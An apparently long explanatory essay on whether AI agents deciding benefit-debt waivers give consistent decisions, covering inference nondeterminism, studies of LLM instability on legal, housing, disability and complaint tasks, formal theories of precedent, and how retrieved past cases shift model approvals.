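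Companies that run language models process requests in batches to save time, and the batches are larger when more requests arrive together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the chip splits its sums. Ms A's file might share a batch with two other requests on a quiet evening and with fifty on a Monday morning. Her scores could then differ in the last few digits, even though neither her file nor the model had changed. Models that run on processors other than graphics chips have the same problem.

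Such tiny differences usually have no effect, because one token scores well above the rest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the agent has written "Repayment would be" and the scores for "difficult" and "manageable" agree to six digits, rounding can decide which word comes next. The model then continues its reasoning from that word and may reach a different verdict. This probably affects borderline cases more than clear ones, because they have more near-ties that could change the verdict.

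Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix. The company rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the calculations, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It released these "batch-invariant" kernels for others to use, and LMSYS describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, built on them.

The fix slows the system down because batch-invariant kernels can't change the split to suit the current batch, as standard kernels can. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes a trade-off between identical results and throughput, the amount of work a machine completes in a given time. A chatbot company with millions of users who expect quick replies may well prefer throughput. A benefits agency whose claimants wait weeks for a letter could more easily accept the delay, although it would need more computing power to process the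 same number of files. An agency that rents a model from an outside company may not have the choice, because that company decides which kernels to run.

Batch-invariant kernels don't remove the random sampling at temperatures above zero. An agency that wants repeatable decisions has to set the temperature to zero or fix the sequence of random numbers the software uses, and keep the rest of the system unchanged.

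### What happens when researchers ask again

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how often this nondeterminism changes a verdict, using 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts. They chose only cases in which one judge had dissented, so that each side had a serious argument. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked each of three leading models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

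A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. By that standard, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. Newer models have long since replaced these three, which date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The test was deliberately strict, counting a question as unstable even if 19 of 20 answers favoured the same party. Two runs picked at random on such a question would disagree only about 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions with such slight instability. Most waiver files are also probably easier than disputes that divided a panel of federal judges.

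In the same study, a legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This bears on Mr B's complaint because the same can happen where an agency has discretion and both outcomes are lawful. A supervisor who checked each letter separately would then find nothing wrong.

Instability also depended heavily on the model. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. An agency could not easily list the difficult files in advance and send them to a caseworker, because the list would differ for each model.

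Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers and whose temperature users could not set below 1. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, so it was probably more stable than GPT-4o at temperature zero. This is a little surprising because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to diverge. Perhaps good lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, but the researchers could not test the cause.

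An agency may also need to rank people, for example when it cannot house everyone who applies. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave a model real questionnaires from people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, two households at a time, and asked which household should get the more intensive help. They calculated a complete ranking from its answers on about 40 per cent of all possible pairs. They then repeated the procedure with the same model and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

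For one small model from Meta, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.13 to 0.25, depending on whether the households were single adults, families or young people. For a small DeepSeek model, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A family near the top in one run could easily be far down the list in the next. The answers that best predicted a household's place also changed from run to run. Some of the difference may arise because each run could have compared a different sample of pairs, but the researchers used more comparisons than the method should need.

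Larger models did better on an easier task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight of them ten fictional pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. The models mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair. But when they had only the household data, they favoured the needier household in some pairs and the household less likely to become homeless again in others. Lay people in an earlier experiment had been inconsistent in the same way. Rerunning a file would not reveal this problem, because a model can give the same answer on each file every time and still follow no clear principle across files.

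The rankings used small models because the researchers would not send confidential records to an outside company. A public body with the same concern might also use small models, so the poor results matter even though far better models exist.

### Experts and models that disagree with their own assessments

In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental* (August 2026), Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues looked for a different kind of inconsistency in decisions about disability certificates. They recruited 18 physicians and 17 psychologists in Poland, who read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. For each person, the participants rated the level of functioning from 1 to 5 and then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term help from somebody else. In the Polish system, a yes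 to the second question can lead to substantial support.

Seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same task three times. Those two are much newer than the models in the experiments on legal questions and housing. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the ratings and the support decisions among either the experts or the models, though one would expect people with lower ratings to get support more often.

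This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it may seem, because the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real link. A person may also function well in general and still need constant help with one essential task. The result still suggests that a system's description of a case may be a poor guide to what it will decide. If the waiver agent summarised Mr B's finances as "severely strained" and then refused him, an official who had read only the summary would be surprised.

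The physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but the physicians granted support in an average of 3.7 of their ten cases and the psychologists in 5.4. Different readings of the Polish rules help explain this gap. Under the rules, support depends on whether a person can meet "basic life needs" without help. Physicians tended to understand this as eating, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. The models generally used the physicians' narrower reading and granted support less often than the psychologists did.

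So replacing the experts with one model would end the disagreement by adopting one side's interpretation. Applicants who need help mainly with communication would lose the chance of getting an assessor who takes the broader view. The law does not specify which interpretation is right, and a public body that chose its model for other reasons might not notice that it had also chosen an interpretation.

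Wodziński and colleagues also tested two changes that should not have affected the decisions. They moved the negative information to the start of some descriptions, and in others they replaced a neutral or cheerful photograph with an unhappy one. Neither change significantly affected the experts' or the models' decisions, although the researchers say the changes may have been too subtle.

### One complaint in thirty-six styles

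Rerunning identical text covers only part of what an agency needs to know, because claimants write their letters differently. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026) tested whether systems' decisions change when the facts stay the same but the writing changes. The cases were Americans' complaints about banks and other financial companies. Each system had to choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary remedy.

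Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, two levels of education, three social classes and three kinds of place, from rural to urban. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them on 72,000 rewritten versions of 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier analysis. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero and GPT-5-mini at its default settings. The third system, Jev, returns a probability for each remedy instead of text. Priest set Jev's threshold so that it paid out as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

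Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. These rates look low partly because monetary remedies were rare, so in most pairs neither version won money. The last column below gives a more informative figure, the chance that a version that won money would lose it in another style. This equals half the published disagreement rate, because the first version wins and the second loses in half of the disagreements, divided by the published share of versions that win.

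| System | Versions that won money | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints on which the 36 versions were not unanimous | Chance that a winning version would lose in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | about 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | about 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match the GPT model | 3.3% or 2.6% | 10.0–12.6% | about 19% or 11% |

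A person awarded money by GPT-5-mini would have had more than a one-in-four chance of being denied it if they had written in another of these styles. That is serious instability, because writing style should not change the decision. The gap between the strict and generous disability judges whom GAO compared was still far larger, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

The facts of a complaint did affect the systems' decisions. Priest made two versions of each of 200 complaints, one adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money and the other presenting the problem as the customer's own mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of monetary remedies was 91.5 percentage points higher for the first version than for the second. Across the three systems, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest average difference between groups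 of writers.

But that ratio can be falsely reassuring. Older, more educated and higher-class styles got slightly better results, and every gap in monetary remedies was below half a percentage point. A group average, like an overall waiver rate, hides changes that cancel each other out. An agency that checked only for bias between groups could pass and still treat many people arbitrarily.

Two other language models compared a sample of the rewritten complaints with the originals to check whether the rewriting had accidentally changed the facts. One found a change that could matter in 3.3 per cent of the rewritten versions and the other in 11.7 per cent. When Priest excluded the suspect versions, GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement in that sample fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent, so most of the instability seems to come from the wording itself.

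GPT-4o-mini also changed some decisions when the text stayed the same. It decided the versions of 100 complaints again some time after the original run, and the new decision matched the old one in 97.2 per cent of cases. This figure covers all three remedies, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for money.

Priest tried to reduce the instability by having a model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this removed most of the average difference between educated and less educated writers, and between social classes, but it did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. The rewriting introduces new wording, which differs slightly across the 36 versions of a complaint. With Jev, the rewriting reversed some of the gaps between groups.

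Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority decision helped only a little. With GPT-4o-mini, two versions of a complaint received different decisions 3.6 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent without rewriting, a difference small enough to be chance. Voting does little for the most doubtful cases. If a model grants a waiver in 60 per cent of runs, the majority of three independent runs favours a waiver about 65 per cent of the time. Two such majorities would still disagree 46 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for single runs.

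GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small, cheap models, well behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models might respond less to style, but GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini. That comparison is imperfect because the two models judged different sets of rewritten complaints. An agency would have to test its own model on its own letters.

### Why repeatability would not settle Mr B's complaint

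Suppose the agency sets the temperature to zero and uses batch-invariant kernels, so that its agent gives the same answer every time it reads the same file. Ms A wrote, "If you take this money back, I can't pay my rent." Mr B, who is in the same financial position, wrote that he "would be grateful if the agency could take his housing costs into account". The agent could still grant her a waiver on every run and refuse him on every run, and an auditor who only reran old files would find it perfectly consistent.

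Mr B is comparing two files, whereas a rerun uses the same file twice. His two files match in every respect relevant to hardship, but their names, dates and wording differ, and any of these can affect a model's scores. The update between March and June could also cause a difference, because two versions can disagree even if each always gives the same result for the same file.

If Mr B applied again with the same letter, a repeatable agent would refuse him again, and he would see no sign that a different sentence might have saved him 1,200 euros. The agency should not treat the second refusal as evidence that the first was right.

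A single run at temperature zero also does not show how close a decision was. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 51 per cent, the agency sees the same verdict as at 99 per cent. The agency could look for close cases by rewording the file several times, or by running the same file repeatedly at a higher temperature, and send those with mixed results to a caseworker. Priest examined a policy of referring the most uncertain fifth of complaints to people and found no sign that it affected some groups of writers more than others, though the test could have missed a small effect.

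The caseworkers who receive those files would also disagree with each other. If one gets a file like Ms A's and another gets Mr B's, the outcomes could differ again unless somebody compares the two files and decides which differences matter.

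## When does a past decision settle a new case?

Legal philosophers and computer scientists have studied for decades how to compare two files in this way. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley wrote HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade-secret disputes by comparing them with decided ones. A later program, CATO, described disputes using a list of 26 factors, which are features of a case that favor one side or the other, such as the defendant having bribed the plaintiff's employee. Both programs could produce good arguments for either side, but neither could determine when earlier cases left a judge no choice. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty proposed a way to determine this, building on a theory of Grant Lamond's, and he developed it with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. Horty (2025) is a book on the subject.

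Most of this work concerns common-law courts. But *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) points out that the same question can arise in civil-law countries. A German authority that has bound itself by a settled practice also has to determine which new cases that practice covers.

### The result model and the reason model

Suppose the agency weighs five factors when it decides whether to waive a debt. Three count for a waiver:

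- w1: the agency's own error caused the overpayment
- w2: the person reported the overpayment promptly
- w3: the person has low savings

Two count for recovery:

- r1: the person knew of the error
- r2: the person has already had a waiver in the past

Ms A's file contained w1, w3 and r2. The agency waived her debt, and its letter gave the agency's error, w1, as the reason.

In the formal theory, a case is a triple (X, R, s), where X is the set of factors in the file, R is the reason the decider gave, and s is the outcome. R may contain only factors that are in the file and favour the outcome. Ms A's case is therefore ({w1, w3, r2}, {w1}, waive).

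Horty describes two theories, which he calls models, of how such a case can bind later ones. Under the result model, which ignores the stated reason, Ms A's waiver settles a new case if the new file contains every waiver factor that hers did and no recovery factor that hers lacked, because the case for a waiver is then at least as strong as hers.

The reason model takes the agency at its word. By waiving her debt because of its own error, even though she had already had a waiver, the agency ranked w1 above r2, which can be written {r2} < {w1}. More generally, if U is a set of factors for one outcome and V is a set for the other, a case ranks U below V when

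U ⊆ the losing side's factors in X, and R ⊆ V.

So w1 together with any other waiver factors also outranks r2. A later decision may not reverse a ranking that the record already contains, and a new case is settled when deciding it the other way, for any possible reason, would reverse such a ranking. Prakken proves that, as long as the record does not contradict itself, this comes down to checking whether the new file contains the precedent's stated reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

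Mr B's file has the same factors as Ms A's, so both models would give him a waiver. Three other files show where the models differ:

| Factors in the new file | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3, r2 | Waive. The file has all of Ms A's waiver factors and prompt reporting as well. | Waive. The agency's error is present and there is no new recovery factor. |
| w1, r2 | Open. Ms A had low savings and this person does not. | Waive. Low savings were not part of the stated reason. |
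| w1, r1, r2 | Open. Low savings are missing, and this person knew of the error. | Open. Ms A did not know of the error, so r1 distinguishes the cases. |

To refuse the person to whom only w1 and r2 apply, the agency would have to hold that an earlier waiver (r2) outweighs its own error (w1). That ranking, {w1} < {r2}, is the reverse of what it decided for Ms A.

The agency can lawfully decide either way for the person who knew of the error, but not for just any reason. If it refuses because of the earlier waiver alone, it contradicts Ms A's case again, so its reason has to include r1. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an airline that kept a passenger's leashed crocodile off a flight because it was a safety or hygiene risk. A court that upheld the ban could later rule for a passenger with a leashed assistance dog, even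 if the dog posed such a risk too. But the court would have to rely on the dog being an assistance animal, because the crocodile was also on a leash.

Suppose the agency refuses because of r1. The record now also contains {w1} < {r1}, which is compatible with the ranking from Ms A's case. The next person whose file has only w1 and r1 must repay, but the record does not settle the case of someone who knew of the error and reported it promptly. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that common-law courts build up a shared ranking of reasons in this way, piece by piece, rather than making rules and then amending them.

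The theory also yields a condition that software can meet or fail. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) treat a decision system as a function that takes a set of factors and returns one of two outcomes or "undetermined". They prove that a record is consistent exactly when some such function fits every precedent and never changes an outcome because the factors favour it more strongly. If the function returns "waive" for a file, it must also return "waive" when someone adds a waiver factor or removes a recovery factor, and the same holds in reverse for recovery. Under the reason model, the function must fit a reduced version of each precedent, containing only the stated reason and the opposing factors. Ms A's case becomes "w1 and r2: waive". An agent that granted Ms A a waiver and then refused one to an otherwise identical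 person who had reported promptly would break the condition, whatever it wrote in its letters.

### Can the agency reread its own reason?

The reason model protects more people than the result model, but only if the stated reason stays fixed. An agency that wanted to refuse the person with w1 and r2 could say that Ms A's waiver had rested on both the agency's own error and her low savings. Ms A would keep her waiver, but the precedent would not cover the new case because that person's file does not show low savings.

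Courts also narrow their past decisions by rereading them. English law once held that employees injured by a colleague could not hold their employer liable. Before this doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by rereading the earlier cases as limited to colleagues engaged in the same activity. Mullins calls this practice restrictive reinterpretation and shows that, without limits, it turns the reason model into the result model. A court can narrow each precedent until its reason includes every factor that favoured the outcome, and the reason originally given then no longer constrains later courts. He would treat such rereadings as limited overruling, which needs its own justification, rather than as ordinary distinguishing.

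An agency could record the reason for a decision when the case enters its precedent store, and treat any later narrowing of that reason as a departure from precedent, which an official has to justify and adopt openly. This seems the right approach, and more urgent for an agency than for a court, because a language model can write a plausible narrower reading of any past waiver in seconds.

A related problem is whether the absence of a factor for one side counts as a factor for the other. If the agency counts "savings are not low" as a factor for recovery, the person with w1 and r2 has a recovery factor that Ms A lacked, and the case becomes open under the reason model as well. This choice can therefore determine whether a past decision settles a new case under the reason model. Prakken shows that it never matters in the result model, where a missing waiver factor already weakens the case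 for waiver.

Horty suggests making the choice factor by factor. Substantial savings plainly count for recovery, but in a trade-secret dispute, the fact that nobody bribed an employee does not count in the defendant's favour. A file may also lack w3 either because the bank statements show plenty of money or because there are no bank statements in it. An agent that treated those two files alike would count missing paperwork as a reason to refuse.

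### Savings, debts and other amounts

A file either includes "low savings" or doesn't, but savings vary in amount. The theory calls a feature that comes in degrees a "dimension". The lower the savings, the more they favour a waiver over recovery.

The result model extends easily to dimensions, since a precedent settles any new case that is at least as favourable on every dimension. But a precedent then settles very few cases. If Ms A had 900 euros in savings, her waiver does not settle the case of someone with 1,000 euros and an otherwise identical file.

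*Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (Horty, 2019) shows that, once cases contain dimensions, the reason model binds in exactly the same cases as the result model. The agency can refuse the person with 1,000 euros and give "savings of at least 1,000 euros" as its reason. That reason did not apply to Ms A, so the refusal does not contradict any ranking in the record. The agency can distinguish any new case in this way if the amount is slightly less favourable than in the earlier one.

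Horty offers two repairs. The first stops the agency from countering a precedent with a reason about the same dimension. If it waived Ms A's debt because her savings were below 2,000 euros, it could not refuse another person below that limit by citing savings again. The second allows only reasons that are acceptable on independent grounds, for example because they use a salient value. It might allow a savings limit that already appears elsewhere in benefits law, but it would rule out one chosen to fall just below the new claimant's balance.

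Prakken describes another solution, in which the decider records how far each amount could have moved without changing the outcome. In his example, a person moved abroad and wanted to change country for tax purposes. They had spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 per cent of their income there. The court allowed the change and added that 12 months would have been enough at that percentage. Someone who spends 24 months abroad and earns 75 per cent there must then get the same result. Under the result model, that case would be open, because 24 months is less than 30.

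For the agency, this means writing "savings below 2,000 euros" in Ms A's decision, not just "900 euros". The limits in different decisions also have to be consistent. If a later refusal on otherwise identical facts stated that savings above 1,500 euros were enough for recovery, the two decisions would require opposite outcomes for a person with 1,800 euros. By stating a limit, the agency would also use a single case to settle a threshold that the legislature left open, and it may not want a front-line decision to do this.

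It can also be hard to say whether an amount, such as savings of 1,500 euros, favours waiver or recovery. Some versions of the theory require a threshold at which the amount switches from favouring one to favouring the other. Prakken, like Bench-Capon before him, doubts that decision-makers can usually supply one. He proposes a version that requires only the direction of the effect (here, more savings make recovery more appropriate).

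### When the record already contradicts itself

A record is formally inconsistent if it ranks some set of factors U below another set V and also ranks V below U. A quick way to find such a conflict is to look for two cases with opposite outcomes where each one's stated reason was also present in the other. Suppose that in June the agency refuses someone whose file contains an agency error (w1) and an earlier waiver (r2), and gives the earlier waiver as its reason. This conflicts with the decision in Ms A's case, because her file also contained an earlier waiver, and the stated reason in her case was an agency error.

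Any agency with thousands of decisions will have some that conflict. The original reason model permits a decision only if it leaves the record consistent. After a single conflict, no new decision can make the record consistent, so the agency could not permissibly decide any case, even one unrelated to the conflict.

*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto 2022) examines Horty's suggested repair, which requires that a new decision add no new inconsistency. Canavotto proves that at least one outcome is then always permitted and that the two are never both required. In her practical test, a past case defeats a proposed decision if it had the opposite outcome and the two contradict each other in the sense above. A past case supports the proposed decision if it had the same outcome, its reason is part of the reason for the proposed decision, and it had at least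 the same opposing factors. A decision is forbidden only if a past case defeats it and none supports it. The number of comparisons grows with the number of past cases rather than doubling with every added factor, so a computer could run the test on a large archive.

Although Ms A's waiver and the June refusal contradict each other, the agency, with both on record, must grant a waiver to another person with w1, w3 and r2. Ms A's case supports the waiver and defeats a refusal based on r2. The June refusal does not support refusing this person, because the person refused in June did not have low savings. If a person has only w1 and r2, each outcome has one case for it and one against it, so the agency may grant or refuse the waiver.

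Under this repair, the agency breaks the rule if it refuses Mr B because of his earlier waiver, since the refusal adds a new inconsistency. But once the refusal is on record, it supports every later refusal on the same factors, so one wrongful decision is enough to free the agency from Ms A's precedent. The agency could prevent this by keeping a contradictory decision out of the precedent store until an official has approved it as a reasoned departure.

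Canavotto also suggests a tie-break for when both outcomes are permitted. One outcome is better if fewer past cases defeat it and at least as many support it. Thirty waivers like Ms A's would then outweigh the refusal in Mr B's case, though the count means less if one model version produced them all.

Courts instead resolve such conflicts by rank and date. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. An agency could likewise rank decisions on appeal above front-line ones. Dates are less helpful because, in the paper's account, a body can overrule its own earlier decision only if its own decisions do not bind it, and Mr B and the agency dispute whether they should. If the latest decision always prevailed, each updated model's decisions would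 overrule those of the previous version.

Di Florio and colleagues also treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous if the later decider could not yet have read the earlier one. An agent that handles hundreds of files in parallel would produce many such decisions, and none of them could serve as a precedent for the others.

### Who chooses the factors, and who finds them in the file?

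The discussion so far has assumed a list of factors, which someone has to write. Legal experts compiled CATO's list for trade secrets from case narratives. The invented agency has no comparable list, and writing one would involve much of the policy judgment that the legislature left to the agency. If the list omits caring for a dying parent, two files that differ only in that respect look identical, and a precedent would settle a case that deserves a fresh decision. The agency would have to let people argue for new factors, or it would risk fettering its discretion.

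Long lists of factors have the opposite drawback. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ (about 67 million) different descriptions of a case. At least under the result model, this makes it "all too easy" to avoid a precedent by pointing to some distinguishing factor. The reason model reduces this problem, but much of it remains.

The paper recommends breaking a dispute into issues and applying precedents to each. In its analysis of trade-secret law, no question depends on more than five others, so at most 32 precedents would settle each one. Fewer than 150 would settle all the questions, even under the result model. Canavotto and Horty (2023) show that the reason model can also be applied to intermediate conclusions. The agency could keep one set of precedents on whether people knew of an error and another on whether repayment would cause hardship.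 A claimant's earlier waiver would then not be a reason to distinguish a precedent about what someone knew.

Finding the factors in a file is also a matter of judgment, and people may need precedents for that too. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives an example from trade-secret law, where one factor is whether the stolen information gave the defendant a competitive advantage. In one precedent it saved the defendant 500,000 dollars and 8 months, and in another 100,000 dollars and 24 months. If m is the money saved in units of 100,000 dollars and t is the time in months, both precedents lie on the line

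4m + t = 28.

A new case with 300,000 dollars and 20 months scores 32, so the factor arguably applies there too. Someone could reply that the line should be lower, because two cases that had the factor don't show where it stops applying. The agency would face similar arguments about what counts as low savings when the rent is high.

Language models can be unstable at this stage too. Suppose Ms A and Mr B both wrote that the payment "seemed higher than usual". If the March version interprets this as ordinary puzzlement and the June version interprets it as knowledge of the error, r1 is added to Mr B's file. A formal check of the outcomes would then show no conflict between his refusal and Ms A's waiver, even though the two versions interpreted the same sentence inconsistently.

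Administrative records often contain too little information to apply either model. If an agency writes only "repayment would not cause you hardship", it restates the outcome without naming a factor that outweighed the others. The result model can still be applied to such a refusal, but only if the file shows which factors were present. A waiver with no stated reason can bind the agency only through the result model, which usually settles fewer cases than the reason model would if the agency had given a short, clear reason. An agency that wanted to keep its freedom in later cases would therefore have a motive to explain its waivers badly.

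An agency would probably ask a language model to find the factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether such models represent legal factors internally. They gave three small open models nearly 8,000 short passages about trade secrets. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) whether a given factor was present. The classifier scored at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

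However, a classifier given only the words and word pairs in each passage was also nearly perfect, so the activations may reflect typical vocabulary rather than an understanding of the legal concept.

Zhang and Ashley then broke the activations down into thousands of features and looked for the one that best indicated each factor. These best features scored between 0.86 and 1.00, which suggests that much of the information is concentrated in a few places. But in the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator both that somebody could have reverse-engineered a product and that the defendant had done so. The waiver agent would have to make a similar distinction between a claimant who could have noticed the overpayment and one who did.

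The passages were also much easier than a benefit file. Another language model wrote them, each was two to four sentences long, and most were built around one factor. In real files, the evidence is scattered over many pages, and some of it conflicts. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the features they found affect the models' answers. An agency could not yet use such a readout to check whether its agent refused Mr B because of r1 or because of something not on the list.

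## What do language models do when they are shown past decisions?

The simplest way to make an agent take account of Ms A's waiver is retrieval. Software searches the precedent store for cases like Mr B's, copies perhaps three of them into the model's input next to the agency's rules, and prompts the model for a decision. Nobody has to write a list of factors or apply a formal model of precedent, but the agency leaves how much the old cases count up to the language model.

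The search can match keywords, or it can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a is the list for Mr B's file and b is the list for an old case, a common measure of their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The software ranks the past cases by this number and returns the top few. Nothing in the formula refers to hardship. Ms A's case could rank below that of someone with large savings who happened to write a letter much like Mr B's.

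### Sorting the cases before counting them

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) adds a step between the search and the decision. Software retrieves the 15 most similar past cases, and a language model compares each one separately with the new case and labels it relevant or not. The relevant cases become precedents to follow, and the others count as distinguished. Ordinary software, not the model, then decides the new case by adopting the most common outcome among the precedents, and it breaks a tie in favour of the most similar case.

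Chen and Zhang tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on two tasks where written rules leave a lot open. The model decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rated from 1 to 5 how toxic two different groups of people would find a post. For comparison, it also did both tasks without cases, using the community's guidelines for the first and a list of signs of toxicity for the second. The cases made its decisions more accurate in four of the five groups, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the gain of 10.6 points could have been due to chance. People who followed the same procedure improved in the same four groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points.

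After sorting the cases, these people also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to agree with the precedents they had picked. In the four groups where the count had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than those of people who had seen only the rules. Reading the old cases seems to have helped them little unless they also had to follow the result. The forum about disputes was again the exception, and free verdicts did better there. Chen and Zhang could not repeat this comparison with the model because the cases did not all fit into its input.

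Part of the advantage comes from how they measured accuracy. They counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the moderators or raters had decided, and the precedents came from those same moderators and raters, so past cases were bound to be a good guide. A benefits agency also has to follow the law, and an AI agent could do well on such a test by following a store full of unlawful waivers.

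The count also cannot take a new argument into account. If the model finds none of the 15 cases relevant, the most similar one still determines the outcome. An agency that used the method would have to send an official any files unlike all earlier ones, or it would risk fettering its discretion.

### Who decides what goes into the store?

If old cases influence new ones, whoever selects the old cases has some power over the new ones. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) would give much of that power to a public court. In this thought experiment, citizens help write a set of principles for the AI systems used in their country, and anyone who believes a system has broken one can bring a case before an "AI Court". The court publishes its rulings as a collection of precedents, and developers must train their most capable models on the principles and the rulings.

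Abiri draws on Case Law Grounding but expects case law to be more useful for training and testing new models than for steering those already in use, because choosing and debating precedents takes time. A model in use could still cite the precedents closest to its decision. People could then argue that their case was different or that the precedent was wrong.

An agency that decides thousands of waivers a year could hardly wait for a court to rule on each kind of hardship, but it would still have to settle who chooses which decisions enter the store. If every decision enters automatically, the store will include mistakes. If the agency chooses, as some American agencies do when they designate precedents, it can leave out generous decisions that it regrets, and Mr B would not know that Ms A's was missing. A court that hears only complaints would also miss Ms A's case, because people who receive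 a waiver have no reason to sue.

### Changing only the outcomes, or only the facts

In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the model never has to weigh past cases against the rules. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to. They kept the new request the same and changed either the facts or the recorded outcome of a past case.

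A member of the team paraphrased nine publicly available policies. Most were companies' rules on refunds, warranties, bookings and travel insurance, and one was the IRS's policy on relief from tax penalties. The same person wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without seeing any past cases, and the researchers kept the 65 that it had approved at least once and refused at least once.

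Each of the 65 requests then had six near-copies, with one to five details changed. Under the rules, three of the copies should have been approved and three refused. The model saw the policy, the request and one of these sets of three, with every case marked APPROVE, every case marked DENY, or no outcomes shown. It was instructed to apply the written criteria to the facts and was not told that past decisions were binding.

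In one request, a customer wants a refund for a video game because an update removed its advertised multiplayer mode. The customer bought the game 9 days ago and has played it for 3 hours. The shop guarantees refunds only below 2 hours of play, but it may grant others. The researchers showed DeepSeek this request with three nearly identical past cases that deserved refusal. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when those cases were marked DENY, and in all six when they were marked APPROVE. Its explanation for one of the approvals cited "similar past cases".

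The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests. Without any past cases, the rate was 55.1 per cent.

| Outcome shown for the three past cases | Past cases that deserved refusal | Past cases that deserved approval |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 73.6% | 44.1% |
| None | 59.2% | 33.1% |
| DENY | 28.7% | 5.6% |

Switching the outcomes from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points, averaged over the two columns. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the rise was 32.7 points on the same requests. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a further run on those policies, DeepSeek reasoned at length before answering, and the rise fell to 37.5 points.

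The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were shown, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved refusal. For Luna the gap was 21.0 points. The model may be comparing the request with the past cases, so that three hours of play looks like a lot next to three customers who each played for less than two. Most of the gap came from the cases that deserved approval, which lowered approvals by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned nothing. The cases that deserved refusal raised approvals by 6.7 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

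The model might have been right to mark a request down if the strong cases showed what the request lacked. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. The gap was about as large on the requests they would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have refused (23.3 points), so the facts did more than correct overly generous decisions.

Some of the table resembles sound reasoning from precedent. Under the result model, an agency that has approved three weaker requests has even more reason to approve a stronger one, and DeepSeek's approval rate is highest in that cell. An agency that has refused three stronger requests should also refuse a weaker one, and there the rate is lowest. But in both of those cells the recorded outcomes break the rules. In the two cells where the record is correct, the result model would roughly leave the new request open,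 yet the approval rate fell below the 55.1 per cent seen without past cases, even when the three past requests had been rightly approved.

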